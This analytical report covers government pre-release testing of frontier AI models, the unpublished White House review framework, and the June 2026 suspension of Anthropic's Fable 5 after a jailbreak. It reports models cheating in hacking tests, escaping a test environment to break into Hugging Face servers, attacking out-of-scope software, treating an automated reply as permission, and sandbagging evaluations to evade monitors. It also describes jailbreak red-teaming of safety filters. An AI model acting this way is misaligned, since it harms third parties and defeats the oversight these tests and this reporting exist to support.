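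The cut from 90 days to 30 matters most to a company that cannot use the waiting time for anything else. At the earlier example's invented $10 million a day, a 90-day wait would cost $900 million and a 30-day wait $300 million. A company that expected to lose $2 billion from a flawed launch might accept the shorter wait if it already suspected a flaw, but probably not the longer one. The comparison is rough, partly because the two periods may end at different stages of a release. If the 90 days ran up to public release, and a developer spent a month with its trusted partners under the final order, the government would lose only one month of access before the public launch, not two.

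On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, which went well beyond anything Trump had signed, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time. An index of government records lists it as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through it with executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The government told the companies it would not publish the text.

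Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to the news site Axios. According to their accounts in Axios' *AI+* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. Users can reach a closed-source model only through its developer. The framework excludes open models, which anybody can download and run, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everybody who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

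If this account is right, the framework may reach further than the order. The order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" could include biology or anything else officials find alarming. A vague definition also gives officials room to bargain. A company that cannot tell whether its model is covered has to ask, and so reveals to the government what it is about to release.

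The exclusion of open models is understandable but hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once its developer has published it, so a test before release would matter more for open models than for any others. Mitchell reports that officials told the companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models. Even with that extension, a voluntary American scheme would probably miss many of them. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models.

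Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that a company can alter a model after the test, because a nearly finished model is much more like the product than an early version is. But it also means the results arrive closer to launch, when changing plans costs the company most. The restriction on employees could add to this problem, because engineers with only limited access to the model during the review would find it harder to use those weeks to fix what the testers report.

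Having no single responsible office is also a drawback. Under the CAISI agreements, a company at least knows whose evaluators ran the test and whom to ask about a surprising result. When several agencies are involved, a developer might get conflicting advice or a warning that no official is prepared to explain.

### Whether taking part is voluntary in practice

Legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

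The June order contains no penalty and no power to refuse permission, so Thierer's phrase is too strong for it. The phrase more plausibly describes how companies behave. A developer that had watched Anthropic suspend two models after a government directive could reasonably decide to cooperate for 30 days to reduce the risk of receiving a similar directive. It might also delay a launch or drop a customer at an official's request, even though no rule required it. The clause against licensing would not prevent this, and the decision would look voluntary to the public.

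The effect may be the opposite for firms outside the briefings. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried these firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) covered the smaller developers' objections. Axios' sources said many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework anyway. But a small company can become a frontier developer within a year or two, and it would then have to learn the rules from the officials applying them.

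### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sent the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and sued all four on 1 September. By then only the cyber director's office had addressed the substance of the request, and it had said it would need more than 20 days, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

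The organisation argued that the government had no obvious reason to treat the framework as secret. The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official had told Axios in August that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes this remark as an admission.

In September the two sides reached an agreement and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government then refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November. In a letter of 30 October, the cyber director's office withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny, a small website that covers disputes over AI. For the framework, the government claimed the exemptions for national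 security, information protected by another law, and internal deliberation and legal advice. It argued disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless officials classified the document later or it contains parts of the secret benchmark. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

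The index that came with the refusal lists 30 records, of which 28 are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government began clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The government said it withheld them because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. These details suggest that in the "joint" choice of partners, a company proposes customers and officials reply with the names they accept.

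This is the best documentary evidence that the trusted-partner system was in use and that officials took an active part. If companies waited for clearance before giving a customer the model, the government was affecting who got early access, regardless of the test results. The index cannot show how often officials removed a name from a company's list. If they never did, the company would have released the model to the same customers without their involvement.

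The remaining record is a 24 May draft of the June order, which includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government cites it as the record on the framework's legal authority. The government's reliance on a draft order rather than a statute is consistent with Protect Democracy's suspicion that no statute expressly authorises the review. A purely voluntary scheme may not need a statute, but a scheme in which officials decide who may buy a product would be harder to justify without one.

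### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Mitchell reports that officials defended keeping the framework private because of national security and because the document was still evolving. The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the government published its test tasks and threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which skills weren't being tested. The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because a public list of organisations that hold an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steal it.

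None of this explains why the public cannot be told how the review works. A hacker gains nothing from learning how long it lasts, which official signs off or what a company promises when it joins. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst, accepted in his reply to the officials that the benchmark might need to be classified, but not the workings of the programme. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified thresholds either. It did ask for the names of participants, which the government has a better case for keeping secret.

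Some people who want more testing are also asking the government to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a coalition of advocacy groups sent to the President on 9 September, thanks the administration for its work and urges it to release the text. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but objects that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that nobody can rule out favouritism in the choice of companies and partners.

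The complaint also compares the government with the industry it reviews. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August OpenAI and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy points out that people working on the problem cannot find out whether the government's review tests for it, so they may be duplicating the government's work or leaving a gap that each side assumes the other has filled.

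Secrecy also makes the effect of testing on releases much harder to study. Suppose a company launches a model three weeks later than its rivals expected. The review is a likely cause if the framework allows officials to extend it or to withhold their approval of partners until the company fixes a flaw. Otherwise, the company probably had its own reasons. While the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is more likely, and the administration can take credit for the delay or deny any part in it. Publishing the framework would not be enough to settle the matter, because outsiders would also need the test findings and the company's original plan. However, the framework would be the easiest of the three to release, since it is only seven pages long.

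### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to maintain internal controls and to have an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

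These terms concern how a company supervises itself and give government testers no new access to models. The signatories also differ from the companies that work with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with testing agreements in May, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

The auditor could still make a government test more influential. If CAISI warned a company's engineers about a model and they launched it anyway, an outside auditor with access to the company's records might find the warning and report it to the board committee. Directors who had read the report would find it harder to claim after an accident that they hadn't known about the warning, which would give them more reason to ask for a delay beforehand. This depends on the auditor's independence and access, and the accord sets no legal penalty for a company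 that hires a compliant auditor or none at all.

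## What the tests found, and what the companies changed

Officials who cannot block a release can influence it only if the developer acts on what they find. The best-documented responses date from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described fixing flaws that government testers had reported. In 2026 the testers' most striking findings were about how well new models can hack, and it is much less clear what any company did in response.

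### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI's experts got early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

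CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The repair followed the report so quickly that the report almost certainly prompted it. Without CAISI, somebody else, possibly a criminal, might have found the flaws later. The findings could not change the release date because the product was already in use. Even if CAISI had found the flaws in June, the company probably would not have postponed the launch, since the repair took only a day.

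NIST (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details, so it adds the government's endorsement but no separate account of what happened.

### Filters against biological misuse

In May 2025, UK AISI began trying to get OpenAI's models to help with biological misuse, and it continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working. The two teams met about once a week.

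The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others with changes to how it enforced its policies. It also retrained some of its classifiers, which are models that flag dangerous requests and answers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the whole system became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a new universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account first.

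OpenAI does not say how long each of these fixes took. It says it chose not to tie the work to an individual launch, so there was no point at which a bad result would have delayed a launch. Some of the fixes were presumably in the filters before the first launch, but others must have come later, because testing continued after it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement OpenAI would have made anyway. The company reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, some of it by other outside partners. However, it says UK AISI found failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reach without the institute's special access. Other testers would therefore have been more likely to miss them, but fixing them also prevents less harm because few attackers could reach them.

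In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. The testers tried these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found weaknesses both before and after release. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

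Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its filters to catch others. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would not have fixed the underlying problem. The redesign is the largest change that either company attributes to government testers. In September 2025 Anthropic was still using another jailbreak, which the testers had produced with an automated system, to improve its defences. Anthropic gives no dates for the fixes and does not mention holding back a launch for any of them.

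Both companies had reasons to publicize these fixes, and a company would not list the warnings it decided to ignore in a post celebrating a partnership. The posts are therefore good evidence that some findings led to fixes, but they don't reliably show what share did.

Safeguards became harder to break over this period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Government testing could have contributed to the improvement, but the companies could also have achieved it on their own. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may already be a poor measure of how safe a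 model is.

When the trends report came out, Narayan said the government works with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". That is only partly true of the 2025 cases. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a product that people were already using, and some of the weaknesses in Anthropic's filters were also found after release.

### A simulated attack on a company's network

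UK AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to measure how well a model can carry out a long attack. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its hacking skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would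 succeed against well-defended systems.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the move from 3 to 6 was a doubling of skill in a month. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 of 10, that range is about 7% to 65%. A model at the bottom of the range would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model at the top would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely. For 6 of 10, the range is about 26% to 88%.

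The ranges overlap a lot. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The scores on The Last Ones alone do not establish that the newer version was better, but the Cooling Tower results are further evidence that it was.

Three successes are enough to show that a model can do something. An attacker can try again, and with a true success rate of 30% would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Even at 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about half. Whether the rate is above zero matters much more to a company deciding whether to release the model than whether it is 30% or 60%.

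Scores can also mislead because models cheat, and a tester who misses the cheating will credit the model with a skill it did not use. UK AISI checked five OpenAI and Anthropic models for cheating in its hacking exercises, and all five tried it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14%) and Mythos Preview in 7.8% of its runs.

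### The same score and a different release

On 30 April 2026, UK AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the hardest set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it was also the second model to complete The Last Ones. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted the same day that the two models were comparable, but GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

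The same government tester gave two models nearly the same score, but only one was on general sale. The score cannot have settled both decisions. The companies may have had different levels of confidence in their safeguards, which a capability test does not measure, or they may have disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that general release was tolerable. It is weaker evidence about the test, because GPT-5.5's filters may have stopped misuse that its score suggested was possible.

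### Attacks that nobody asked for

In late July 2026 several models misbehaved during UK AISI's own tests, for which the institute had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. In 19 instances across 122 attempts, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. The unsanctioned actions failed, and the institute knew of no harm. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise through a supply-chain attack, by corrupting software that other people rely on.

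AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute chose the permissive conditions to find out what the models could do. OpenAI, whose models were also involved, stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The clearest change afterwards was at the institute, which had tightened the security of its evaluations by 1 October.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether it would attack software outside the scope of its task. The tests ran in a simulation with no access to live systems, and the testers turned off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

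Running Astra and Sol 48 times each could produce exactly these percentages. If the institute did that, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and the difference is probably not due to chance. When the testers rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission.

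The institute said the experiment's main weakness was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. It still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, because a monitored coding job is very different from a hacking exercise with the filters off. But the British MPs worried about this kind of disagreement between public and company assessments, and in this case the government test added something that the company's tests had not shown.

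When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it very probably knew of the institute's finding that the model attacked targets outside its scope. Commentary on the launch, including Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, already mentioned the finding, and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covered it well before the institute published its own post.

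OpenAI did launch Astra with a new system that seems to fit the finding. It monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools. UK AISI had suggested that monitoring might be needed, but OpenAI says it based the system on its internal one and attributes the launch safeguards to its experience of using Astra inside the company. The government test may have strengthened the case for the monitor, but OpenAI does not credit the test in anything it published.

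### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had become too easy, so UK AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier network, it has serious security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Experts from the security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

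On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

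With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The contrast with Sol is much stronger evidence of a real difference than the contrast between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Even if the institute had run Sol only three times, two equally good models would produce such a clean split by chance about once in 455 tests.

The result has limits that more runs would not remove. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error put the models further inside the network than the testers had intended, although the models still had no passwords. The network had automated protection but no security team, one important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked recent patches. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any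 hardened organisation (*UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine). He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

The institute considers its figures "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might score higher with better tools or a human guide (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*). That is a fair description of the models' general skill, but the setup error and the missing defences made this network easier to beat than it should have been.

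The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The launch therefore came at most a few days after testing ended. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help and required extra security checks for wider access. It did not say that the test had led to either measure. OpenAI had probably planned both before testing began, since a company could hardly design a vetting scheme in two or three days.

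Only the defenders visibly changed course. The NCSC told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch exposed systems within hours. Haigh expected open models to match Astra's hacking skill during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by four to six months. If so, postponing Astra would have given defenders a few more months at most, and only if rival developers had waited too.

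### What a clean result can show

When a model fails a hacking test, or a filter withstands every attack, the company has a reason to go ahead. How good a reason depends on the number of attempts. Suppose testers attack a filter 20 times, independently, and fail each time. If every attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^20

which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the attack works less than about 14% of the time.

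That is weak reassurance. An attack that works one time in 20 would produce a clean result in this test 36% of the time, but someone who tried it 100 times would almost certainly succeed. The testers would need about 300 clean attempts to bring the limit below 1%. At Zero Energy's median price of $168 a run, this would cost roughly $50,000, which is little to a government or a large AI company, though finding the time before a launch may be harder.

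More attempts do not help find an attack that the testers never thought of. In practice, attempts are also seldom independent. After one fails, people often try a variation on the same idea, so 20 failures may provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

A reassuring test result can also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower exercise. UK AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. Five weeks later, the newer version finished the exercise three times. A company that had relied on the April result would have had to reconsider within one product cycle.

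A newer worry is that models may underperform on purpose. OpenAI reports that when its researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing. The company had instructed it to do this, so the experiment does not show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted. But a tester who sees such a model fail now has less reason to believe that it cannot do the task.

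### When the findings became public

UK AISI dates most of its posts, so their dates can be compared with the release dates. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the release date for o1, which both governments tested before its launch. The first Mythos Preview results were public by 14 April 2026, when Help Net Security published *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

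| Model | Finding | Release | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Joint US–UK evaluation | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws | July 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 6 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Weaknesses in biological safeguards | August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 on The Last Ones | 7 April 2026 (announced, limited access) | by 14 April 2026 | up to 7 days |
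| GPT-5.5 | Second model to finish The Last Ones | by 30 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | already on sale |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 on The Last Ones | 7 April 2026 (original version) | 13 May 2026 | 36 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of runs | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 (reports about the time of release) | 25 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 on Zero Energy | 3 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 89 days |
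| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 on Zero Energy | mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | about 2 weeks |

In every row, the full findings came out after the model was released or announced. A hospital deciding whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra on its first day could not have known about Zero Energy, and customers and lawmakers could not have cited it to press OpenAI to wait.

The table does not show when the developers learned of the findings, which matters more for the release itself. CAISI told OpenAI about the ChatGPT Agent flaws long before the public heard of them. UK AISI's team met OpenAI's engineers nearly every week before GPT-5 came out. The institute also gave its Zero Energy findings to the Prime Minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber. For most of the capability tests, neither side has published when the company received the results. OpenAI had a chance to act on the Zero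 Energy figures before many customers had the model if it received them on 14 November, but not if it received them on 25 November.

An early report could help attackers or rival developers, and these are good reasons to publish late. They are strongest before the launch and before the repair. They do not explain well why the public should wait 89 days for a capability score, although that test may not have been ready in September.

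### Whether a better safeguard is a release decision

These cases may show that government tests improve safeguards without affecting release timing. Both companies' accounts solidly support the claim about safeguards, though the companies chose which examples to publish. The only evidence on timing is that neither company mentions delaying a launch because of a government finding, and an outsider would probably not have noticed a short delay.

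The usual reply is that improving a safeguard is a decision about deployment, because it changes what the released model will do for users. Safety frameworks strengthen this reply, because a tester who breaks the filters a framework requires has in effect given the company a reason to delay the launch. If the filters hold, the company may launch sooner.

The reply goes too far if it means that every patch is a release decision. OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found the flaws, and the fix made the product safer without changing who could buy it or when. The redesign of Anthropic's safeguards is a better candidate, but it would fully count only if Anthropic would otherwise have launched a model with the old design, or if it delayed a launch until the new design was ready. Anthropic has not said whether either is true.

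It is also hard to tell which safeguards government testing influenced. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. This is a large change in how a model reaches the public, and OpenAI's explanation for it does not depend on a government test.

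eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a tester without early access misses the period when a company can still change its safeguards before launch. If the tester finds a weakness in a filter after launch, repairing it protects later users but doesn't help anyone harmed before the repair.

The difference between safeguards and dates may also arise simply because a new filter usually costs a company less than a delay. But nobody can remove a model's ability to break into networks without making it worse at the legitimate security work that customers want. A company that takes a finding of this ability seriously can add filters, limit who gets the model, or delay the release, and the last two reduce its sales. Findings from the 2026 hacking tests would therefore be the most likely to change a release date or a list of customers, but no company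 has described making such a change in response to those tests.

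## The two releases the US government interrupted or narrowed in June 2026

Twice in June 2026 the US government changed when a new AI model was available and who could use it. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline for everyone. Later that month it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first, and OpenAI agreed. Government testers examined the models in both cases, but it is hard to say how much the tests contributed to these changes.

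### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

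In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks probably existed, as they do for every model. The statement does not give the governments' share of the testing hours or specify which smaller flaws the testers found.

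In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the 9 June date and heard no objection. A source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* claimed that government testing was complete and that Anthropic had received approval to deploy Fable. According to both accounts, which come from Anthropic's side, voluntary testing did not delay this launch.

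On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

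Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

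Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before supplying either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and said the order would in effect take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

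### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave its fullest public defence. He said that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that officials issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Lutnick's letter gave the broader reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

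Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. It tested eight other models, including its small, much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

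The published evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument. Anthropic named the models it tested, so anybody with Amazon's report could check its claim, whereas the government published no tests. But the comparison with weaker models does not completely answer the government's concern. If a simple prompt gets past the filter and produces something harmless, a cleverer prompt might produce something that only Mythos can produce. GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs, but it could do less harm if someone got past its filters. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

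Amazon's finding is compatible with the earlier testing, because the testers had reported finding no universal jailbreak and Amazon found a narrow one. The government's testers either missed this kind of bypass, or found something similar and did not think it serious enough to stop a launch. If the second explanation is right, the government changed its mind within three days of the launch about how much risk it would accept.

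### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and officials from several agencies joined the technical talks. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency said Anthropic's changes weren't good enough, and the company made more.

If this unnamed official is right, this is the clearest public example of government test findings keeping a frontier model off the market. If the two agencies had accepted the first repair, Fable could have returned sooner. But the agencies had this influence only because the order already kept the model offline. Before 9 June, Anthropic could have disagreed with their findings and launched anyway.

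Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use it, and attached a list of the organisations that no longer needed a licence. More than 100 American institutions got access, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to its other partners.

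The main change to Fable was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The second claim matters because someone who keeps trying will probably get past the classifier eventually.

The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. These extra refusals brought little extra safety if Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, but they were well justified if Sacks is right.

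Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, in which CAISI rejected the company's first changes. Neither account comes from CAISI, and both could be accurate if CAISI thought the filters were the best available but still inadequate for a model this good at hacking.

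Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He added that his department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW.

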